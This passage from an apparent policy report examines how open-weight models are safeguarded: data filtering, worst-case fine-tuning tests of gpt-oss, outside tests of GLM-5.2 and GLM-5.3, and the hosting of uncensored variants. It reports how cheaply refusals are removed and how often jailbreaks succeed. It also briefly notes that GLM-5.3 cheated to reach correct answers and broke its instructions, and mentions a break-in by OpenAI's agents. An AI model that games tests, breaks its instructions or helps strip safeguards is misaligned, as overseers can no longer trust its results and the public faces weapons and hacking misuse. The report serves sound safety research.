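The models in these experiments are small by current standards, but Rathi and Radford found that filtering gets stronger as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing medical tokens left the model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents left it no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Filtering by token catches medical passages in documents that are mostly about something else, and it spares the harmless text around them.

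Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters, in experiments on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. They suspect that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which any text can teach, while more of what a large model learns about a subject comes from documents on that subject, so it loses more when those are missing.

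A model can be released with less knowledge of a subject and still be quick to retrain on it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model had to be trained on to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. It compared filtering alone with filtering plus either unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose knowledge of a subject, or suppression during pretraining. In suppression, every fiftieth training step is followed by one that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents.

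| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Filtering alone did not become more durable as the models grew. Larger models did need more retraining in Maiwald and colleagues' work on protein models, so the evidence is mixed. Suppression made the largest model about 20 times harder to retrain, but retraining it still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of its pretraining data.

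These figures are not comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical papers well, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer hard questions on a much narrower subject. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen their filter by adding deliberately false text about biological threats to the training data. The false text gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

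All of these methods depend on finding the hazardous text. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, so their filter missed hazardous documents in the other half. The filtered model learned the excluded subjects about as well as a normal model does after 85 percent of its training. Casper and colleagues note that internet text comes in many languages and that a developer may not discover a filter's mistakes until the end of a long training run.

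Roland and colleagues propose a method that is less affected by missing labels. They add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject, steer what the network learns about the subject into that module, and then delete the module. With half the labels missing, this lowered the figure from 85 percent to 60 percent. A developer could publish the weights without the modules and reserve the complete model, with its sensitive abilities, for approved users.

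### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using the text, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

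This weakness matters more now that models can look things up. OpenAI, for instance, trained gpt-oss to search the web and open pages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model adds little. That argument is convincing when the answer is in one readable abstract, but less so when the answer is scattered across twenty technical papers, because a capable model could save a novice much of the work of understanding and combining them.

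### Which harms filtering can address

Filtering is most plausible as a safeguard against harms that depend on specialised knowledge that is rare in ordinary text and hard to obtain elsewhere. Biological weapons are the best-tested case. Chemical and nuclear weapons probably fit as well. Roland and colleagues' results for nuclear physics offer some support, although they measured only how well small models predict technical papers. Even for these harms, filtering hinders a novice who downloads a model more than an expert group with its own data.

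The developer also has to accept losing neighbouring knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that removing a whole field of science or engineering gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic. A model trained on the rest of virology may infer much of what a narrow filter removed. In the medical experiments, performance fell more in biology than in other subjects, so filtering broadly for safety may make a model less useful to biologists.

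Cyberattacks are a much harder case. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it, and much of that skill is understanding code. A developer could delete hacking manuals from the training data and still leave most of the ability in place, but deleting enough code to remove it would ruin the model for programmers, who are among its main users. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

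Roland and colleagues did manage to filter out cybersecurity, but they removed academic papers and tested whether the model could predict more such papers. A model could fail that test and still find a bug. Models also learn some of their coding skill after pretraining, as gpt-oss did when OpenAI trained it on coding problems, and filtering the pretraining text doesn't remove what they learn then.

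Filtering also works poorly against fraud, harassment and propaganda. Writing a scam email takes fluency and some sense of what people find believable, and a model learns both from almost all of its training data. To prevent these harms, a developer who releases weights still depends on refusal training.

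## What developers test and do before they release weights

Before release, a developer who has to rely on refusal training can still find out what the model would do without it, and can decide not to publish the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace's team trained private copies of it to be as harmful as they could make them, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and measured the results.

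In testing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Most attackers have far less. A much richer attacker would hardly need gpt-oss, because they could train a similar model themselves. The gpt-oss training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, according to OpenAI's model card. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, though the attacker would also need the staff and the data.

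The model's refusals were easy to remove. As released, it gave safe replies to 98 to 99 percent of prompts that contained a known jailbreak, about the same as OpenAI's closed o4-mini. After further training, it refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general ability.

In one test, models write long answers about creating biological threats. Human experts score about 20 percent. The released model scored about zero because it refused, while the modified copy scored higher than the experts. A developer who tested only the released version would have missed this capability.

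Wallace and colleagues also tried to make the model more capable. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and taught it to search the web. They then compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", its threshold for serious danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, and the two models scored about the same on average.

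The model remained weak at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after the researchers added training for that skill. On one such test, every model scored below the median expert's 42 percent.

The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking-competition puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the exercises in simulated computer networks.

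These failures happened because the original gpt-oss managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. It never refused during the hacking tests, so refusals don't explain them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws can make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden in somebody's network probably can't.

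### How the results informed the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in biology or hacking. The company also considered marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what other tools already allow. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that were already public.

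On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, at least one of these models scored close to the modified gpt-oss. The modified gpt-oss was clearly better on the fourth, which covers unpublished laboratory protocols. In SecureBio's tests, the modified gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, and their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

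The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The researchers gave their own model extra training and web access but tested the three rivals largely as released, so the rivals' worst cases could be worse than the tests measured.

Marginal risk is a poor rule for a whole industry, though. Suppose every new model scores 3 points more than the best one already available, and every developer considers 3 points too few to matter. After ten releases, the public has a model that scores 30 points more than the best one available at the start, and no developer has broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

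The worst-case estimate also depends on how hard OpenAI tried. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests used harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. The model will remain available as training methods improve, so even an accurate estimate for August 2025 would eventually be too low.

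OpenAI showed unpublished details of its data and training to outside reviewers, who submitted 22 recommendations on its method. The reviewers were the AI evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI acted on 11 of the recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent. For instance, it replaced an outdated virology test and added a protocol test whose questions the model could not have seen in training. However, OpenAI chose the reviewers, set the threshold and made the decision.

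### Few developers publish such tests

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten language models released that year. They took the most downloaded model or model family from each of the ten most popular developers, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of deliberately modified copies. They knew of no published pre-release tests of this kind for any other leading open-weight model.

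Six of the ten developers mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, and two of them wrote three sentences or fewer about it. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or giving limited access to it before publishing the weights (staged release). Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. Some of the companies had also published separate filter programs, which the review did not count.

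They suggest three reasons why developers don't report using these methods: developers don't use them, they use them without saying so, or the methods aren't good enough yet. The third reason is a fair excuse for leaving out tamper-resistant training, since outside testers have broken most of the published versions, but a weak one for leaving out tampering tests. OpenAI showed in 2025 that a developer could run these tests, and researchers have published free toolkits for them. A developer that publishes no tests of modified copies has chosen either not to run them or not to share the results.

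Casper and colleagues point out that companies also have little to gain from tampering tests. The tests cost money, and a bad result is an argument against the release.

Their finding covers models up to October 2025, before the most capable open-weight models of 2026 came out. One of those was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the company had reported no benchmark results for the model's safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking. CAISI measured all three itself.

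### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 plainly malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into working attacks (exploits). The model never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking when the request has no openly malicious framing. An attacker who leaves out the motive may therefore get help without first removing the model's safeguards.

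GLM-5.2's light refusals of exploit-building requests may be partly a deliberate choice by Z.ai. Training the model to refuse all such requests would also have hurt defenders, who build exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Axios reports that it turned to the model after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping.

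That defence doesn't cover biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored compliance and detail but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results measure the model's willingness to help and provide little evidence of how useful its help would be.

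The comparison with American models is also uneven. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use, while it tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on. This fairly compares what each company offers the public, but it doesn't show whose refusal training is better.

CAISI did not test any copy of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested misuse only through prompts. This leaves out the easiest way to misuse an open-weight model for anyone who can run the weights or find a modified copy.

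The assessment also came too late to affect the release. CAISI finished it on 8 July and published the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), a month after the model became publicly available to download.

### Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai took more precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 and gave selected partners access during that time. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying weights.

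Baptista and Chen list the safeguards that Z.ai described:

- systems that screen risky requests
- monitoring of the model's work
- training to reject malicious tasks
- a "trusted access" programme that would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users

Only the training is part of the weights, so the other three measures don't restrict people who run a downloaded copy. The trusted-access programme is the oddest of the four, because a developer can't reserve an ability for verified users if it is in a public file. Anthropic later obtained complete exploits from the released model, so the model evidently had the ability.

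*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that outside groups, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Venustech, had tested the model with Z.ai. The tests turned up 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, with more than 1,000 of the flaws rated medium or high risk.

These results are useful to the people who maintain that software, but they describe what the model can do and don't show how hard it is to remove its refusals.

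Z.ai had also chosen to give the model its hacking ability. According to Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the company attributes the newer model's hacking skill to longer and more varied post-training. Z.ai reported that the model's ExploitBench score more than doubled, to 54.4 percent. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

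This improvement suggests that worst-case tests can underestimate what a model could do with more training. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking, but its performance barely improved. Z.ai gave a different model much more of this training and doubled its score. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another well-equipped team could in principle have trained them in the same way. CAISI's July measurements of GLM-5.2 were accurate for the model as released but greatly understated what it could do with further training. Z.ai's training may have cost far more than the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker, but a government could afford it.

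### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their own assessment 12 days later, and they report that CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Like CAISI's comparison, this one is between a downloadable model and a hosted service, to which the developer can add filters.

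Anthropic also tested what the model could do once it complied with requests. In a summary of the research, Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. Anthropic's figure for GLM-5.3 is much lower than the 54.4 percent Z.ai reported, most likely because the benchmark's usual score gives credit for partial progress.

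In another test, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, and evidence that a free rival is dangerous helps it sell its own models and defend its decision to restrict Mythos. The 64 to 100 percent range deserves the most caution because it depends on which techniques and tasks Anthropic chose.

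The findings on ability are better supported. Z.ai said the model was strong enough at hacking to justify a delay, and CAISI and Japan's institute tested it independently. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI security company Irregular also tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, Irregular found that the model broke its instructions. Because the weights are public, Z.ai or anyone else with the hardware can repeat Anthropic's tests, which outsiders can't do with an unreleased closed model.

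At the launch, Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software need advanced tools as much as large companies do, and that a few providers of closed models should not control those tools. It also offered to check selected open-source projects for flaws. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders. They and Z.ai disagree about whether that help outweighs what attackers gain, and safeguard tests can't settle that question.

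### Did the more careful release keep its safeguards?

OpenAI estimated the worst case before release and published its method, so it was more careful than Z.ai in this important respect. The table compares the two releases.

| | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions the developer described | Data filtering, refusal training, tests of harmful modified copies, outside review of the method | Refusal training, screening and monitoring, two weeks of restricted access |
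| Refusals in the released model | Safe replies to 98–99% of jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's tests | Simple techniques succeeded 64–100% of the time in Anthropic's tests |
| Removal of refusals | Almost none left after further training by OpenAI | About $1,200 for an experienced team, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Hacking ability | No simulated network exercise completed without hints | Complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts |

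The figures for the released models come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two companies' refusal training. OpenAI's jailbreak prompts covered violence, crime, abuse and sexual content, while Anthropic's tests covered hacking. gpt-oss also never refused in its own hacking tests.

OpenAI took care with the safeguards in gpt-oss, and the model resisted known jailbreaks about as well as one of the company's closed models. OpenAI's researchers were still able to remove its refusals. If safeguards failed mainly because developers made too little effort, those refusals should have been much harder to remove.

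An attacker who removed the refusals from gpt-oss in 2025 got a model that was poor at hacking and about as good as o3 at assisting with biology. Removing them from GLM-5.3 a year later exposed more hacking ability, since that model could sometimes build a complete browser exploit by itself.

OpenAI deserves only some of the credit for that difference. The gpt-oss model was weaker mainly because it was older and because the hacking practice OpenAI gave it didn't make it much better. The model met the company's own standard in testing, so OpenAI did not have to give up the release to be cautious. The company's caution would have faced a harder test if the modified copy had reached High.

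*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for two weeks and then released it to everyone.

Developers' choices therefore matter most before the weights are public, when a company decides which skills to train into a model and whether to publish it.

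### What staged release can achieve

A developer can open a model to a few testers, then to paying customers on its own servers, and only later publish the weights. Until then, it keeps the control that comes with hosting the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that it could also offer fine-tuning as a service during this period. It would want to let customers train the model fairly freely, because the purpose would be to see how people modify it.

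Outside testers can also use the time before release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI published the weights. According to CAISI, the assessment gave the model 32 percent on ExploitBench, well above the 21.4 percent CAISI had given GLM-5.2. Moonshot could have read the assessment while it still controlled every copy of the weights. The equivalent findings for GLM-5.2 came a month after its release.

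Such findings prevent harm only if the developer acts on them. Z.ai announced at the start how long it would wait and kept to that, so the delay mainly gave defenders a head start. Under a stricter plan, the developer would state in advance which test results would postpone or cancel the release.

Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders a short head start. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and users then need time to install the fix. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview about five months before it published its analysis of GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In its analysis of GLM-5.2, UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months. Barry estimates 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models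 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If defenders use the closed models during that time, they get a much longer head start than Z.ai's delay gave them.

There are also technical halfway stages, in which people hold part of a model or a locked copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe three, each with serious problems:

- **Split models.** The user's machine runs some layers of the network and the developer's server runs the rest. The two have to exchange data for every word, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers if they are a small part of the whole.
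- **Hardware locks.** The model runs only on approved secure chips, which many users don't have.
- **Encrypted models.** The user has the weights in encrypted form and needs the developer to encrypt each input. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion.

None of these is an open-weight release, because the user can't run the whole model independently. They could give a developer more time to learn about its model, but they offer no protection once the full weights are public.

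### What licence terms can achieve

A licence sets out what people may legally do with the weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change the model and sell the result if they keep the licence notice. The American start-up that was selling a less restricted version three days later therefore didn't need Z.ai's permission. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence and added a usage policy.

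A stricter licence could prohibit harmful uses or the removal of safeguards. This would matter most to companies, which can be identified, have assets to lose, and have customers who may ask whether a product is legal. The start-up would have had a harder time selling its version if the licence had banned it. A licence would do less to deter criminals, who already accept much greater legal risks than a breach of contract, or hobbyists who publish under pseudonyms and are hard to sue.

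Meta's licence for Llama requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy, but this probably does not strongly discourage people from removing refusals. Alibaba has released most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which has no such policy. Llama and Qwen are the two most frequently modified model families, and each accounts for about 30 percent of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs counted. The comparison is rough because the families differ in popularity and age, so Llama might have had more variants without the policy.

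To enforce a licence, a developer also has to find out that somebody has broken it. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights that one model descends from another, but Casper and colleagues write that mapping a whole platform this way would take millions of comparisons, and that existing methods don't deal with merged models. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model, can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression. People make these same changes when they produce and redistribute uncensored variants.

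Strict terms can also get in the way of safety research. Casper and colleagues note that some major developers do not consistently promise to leave good-faith testers alone, and that some use legal terms that obstruct safety evaluations. Without an exception for research, a licence that banned removing safeguards would cover the tampering tests that most developers don't publish, and it would probably deter university researchers more than the people it was meant to stop.

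## What hosting platforms and laws can do after release

A developer can enforce a licence only against people it can find and sue. A hosting platform can remove an uncensored variant without going to court, because the files are on its own servers. But it can't remove copies stored elsewhere, and other people have usually downloaded the variant by the time the platform takes it down.

Most AI laws put duties on whoever uses a lot of computation to train a model, so they don't cover people who only remove a model's refusals, which takes very little computing power.

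### What a host can do with a file

After reviewing a report, Hugging Face may ask the uploader for changes, lower the content's ranking, label it, disable access to it, restrict interactions, or close the account, according to an archived copy of its content policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. Uploaders can also "gate" a model so that people have to request access.

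| Measure | Effect on new users | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Label | They click through a warning before they see the model's page | None |
| Lower ranking | They are less likely to come across the model, but anyone with the name or link can still get it | None |
| Gating | They have to accept conditions or wait for approval | None, and anyone with access can pass the files on |
| Removing one repository | They can't download it there, and programs that fetch it from that page fail | Copies on users' machines, in other accounts and on other platforms keep working |
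| Closing an account | They lose everything the account published, including harmless models | As for a single repository |

Gating is also weak because Hugging Face lets each model's author decide whether users must request access. Whoever publishes an uncensored variant has either removed the refusals or repackaged the result, and so has little reason to turn anyone away.

### What happened when a large redistributor disappeared

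The second-largest redistributor in the 10a Labs survey had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models, 11 percent of the copies found. After the researchers finished collecting data, the account's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face closed the account or the owner left.

When the account's pages disappeared, the producers' originals remained available, as did any compressed copies made by other redistributors. People who had already downloaded a file could still use it or upload it elsewhere, and anyone with modest skills could compress the original again.

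10a Labs concludes that the 936 copies are still available elsewhere. That is probably true of the popular ones, but the survey does not report how many of the 936 had a surviving equivalent. Some variants are copied far more than others, so some obscure ones may have lost their only compressed version. Anyone who wanted one of those would need a more powerful computer or would have to compress the model themselves, which is trivial for a professional but an obstacle for a casual user.

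Uncensored models made up 74 percent of the account's output, so the disappearance also removed other material, about a quarter of the total.

Copies of a file can remain available after a platform removes it, even when nobody disputes the removal. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes five models with hidden malicious content, including a program that gives an attacker control of the user's computer. Hugging Face disabled all five, but people had already downloaded them 2,428 times, and one copy was still available on Ollama, a separate registry that many application builders use.

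### Hugging Face's policy on paper

The policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It also prohibits content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code.

Neither rule mentions removing refusals. A variant that will write a computer virus on request will usually also summarise a contract or write a love scene, so it is hard to say what its maker designed it to do. The rule on malicious code could be read to cover any model that writes malware when asked, but it would then also cover some models whose developers never altered the refusals.

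Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories if developments in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. It could therefore remove all uncensored variants now, without first settling the wording of its policy, but it has chosen to leave thousands of them on the platform.

The policy also predates the automated removal tool and was written well before GLM-5.3. The version in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, last captured in October 2026, is dated April 2025. It requires uploaders to take steps in advance to minimise the risk that their models could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, but it has no matching duty for cyberattacks or weapons.

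### How the company applies it

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating missing safeguards in July 2026. In early October the company took down one of them, a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking.

The same uploader kept several other models on the platform. One was another GLM-5.3 variant with its refusals removed. Unlike the removed model, it had no reference to attacks in its name, and the uploader asked users to accept conditions before accessing it. The uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Other people's models also stayed up, even though they were openly marketed for attacks. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative said they built it for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating working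 ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

If the policy depends on what a model is designed for, the ransomware example looks like a clearer violation than many borderline cases, and it is hard to see what principle would exempt it. The most likely explanation is that Hugging Face acts on what people bring to its attention. In its *Moderation* guide, Hugging Face tells users to report a repository through a menu. Each report opens a public discussion, which may deter people who would rather not confront an uploader publicly. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the policy, the company said that it preferred users and uploaders to resolve conflicts together and would intervene only when necessary.

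Hugging Face gave a similar answer in an earlier dispute about sexual deepfakes. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quotes the company's head of communications, who said its team is always working to identify content that breaks the guidelines and asked people to report what they find. She did not respond to further questions about whether the company was looking for such content itself.

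Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The deal had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 and that the platform would remain independent. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open, but that doesn't settle how it would treat uncensored variants. It might restrict them because a company of its size has more to lose from a scandal, but it also has a reason to allow them, since it sells the chips on which people run them.

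### Whether to act on the few large redistributors

10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain. The three largest redistributors made about half of the compressed copies, so a host that acted against them would reduce supply more than one that acted against any three producers.

Reducing supply in this way would mostly affect people with little skill. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is different. Ollama may have more influence than Hugging Face because many application builders use the variants it carries by default. Removing one model family from a default catalogue could change more behaviour than deleting hundreds of unused models.

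Many of the people who would lose access mean no harm. The developer of the automated removal tool says most demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's reporting. He is not a neutral source, and he gives no figures in that article. But Woodward, who worries about the models, also accepts that they help security professionals investigate flaws.

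Hugging Face itself had to turn to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after the July break-in. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) urges other security teams to have an open model running before they need one. This is a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for uncensored variants, because nothing in his account suggests that anyone had to remove GLM-5.2's refusals first.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks of models without safeguards outweigh the benefits, 何 reports. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the foundation for abliteration, wants a middle ground that lets people customise a model without removing nearly every restriction. Hosts can't rely on such a method yet, but it would help them too, because they could ask a security researcher why the narrower version wasn't enough.

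A second objection is that removed models would move to another host. In 2025 Civitai, a platform for image models, banned models that produce likenesses of real people after pressure from payment companies. Its users organised to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people*. Civitai had given its users notice, which made the models easier to save.

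Moving the files costs little. Faisal reports that 226,310 repositories in the most common compressed format held 2.56 petabytes, or about 11 gigabytes each. At that size, all 936 copies from the vanished account would take up

936 × 11 GB ≈ 10,300 GB,

which fits on one large hard drive. Serving them to the public is another matter. If 10,000 people download one 11-gigabyte model, the host has to send 110,000 gigabytes, and Hugging Face does this for free. A smaller site would have to find the money, and its users would have to find the site. Relocation therefore preserves the models but probably shrinks the audience, at least until another large platform takes them in.

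Judging intent is harder than either of these problems. According to GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools*, the company considers how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which outside sites it links to and what help its maintainers give. This works fairly well for an application, which is built for a particular job. A set of weights has no configuration to inspect, so the host has to rely on the name and description, which an uploader can rewrite in a minute. In its October takedown, Hugging Face removed the variant advertised for attacks but left up a similar one that the same uploader had given a blander name.

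Closing the accounts of some of the largest redistributors would remove too many models that aren't uncensored. The third largest had converted more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were uncensored copies, so a ban would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one. It makes more sense to remove particular models that their makers advertise for crime, along with every compressed copy, and to apply the rule to all uploaders. This would leave most uncensored variants online. Removing more of them would mean restricting general-purpose tools because of what some users do with them.

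### Who has a legal duty

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals for a few dollars, and posts the result. The table shows who has a duty under the main AI rules.

| Rules | Original developer | Person who removed the refusals | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act and Digital Services Act | Some paperwork; risk assessment and mitigation for the largest models | None as a model provider, on the Commission's usual test | Has to deal with notices of illegal content |
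| California: SB 53 | Safety framework and incident reports for the largest models | None | None |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | None | None |
| United States: voluntary testing framework | Reportedly none for open models | None | None |
| China: generative AI measures | Applies if it runs a public service in China | Applies if they run a public service in China | General duties to remove prohibited content |

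Ordinary law still applies in all these places, so someone who uses an uncensored variant to defraud people still commits fraud. An EU directive of 2013 makes it a crime to distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for breaking into computers, if the distributor intends others to use it for that. Prosecutors, like Hugging Face, would have difficulty showing what a general-purpose model is for.

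### The European Union's one-third test

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, who is normally its developer. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply if the weights are public under a free and open licence.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

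A person who modifies a model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that this happens when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses a threshold of one third of the computing that went into training the original. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, a modifier would need about

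2,100,000 ÷ 3 = 700,000 chip-hours.

Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing, enough for two or three hours. Anthropic's researchers used 2,200 hours of computing on GLM-5.3, and even that would be about 0.3 percent of this threshold.

If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The first threshold is also far out of reach. A processor running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8 × 10²¹ in 2,200 hours, about 1/400 of that threshold.

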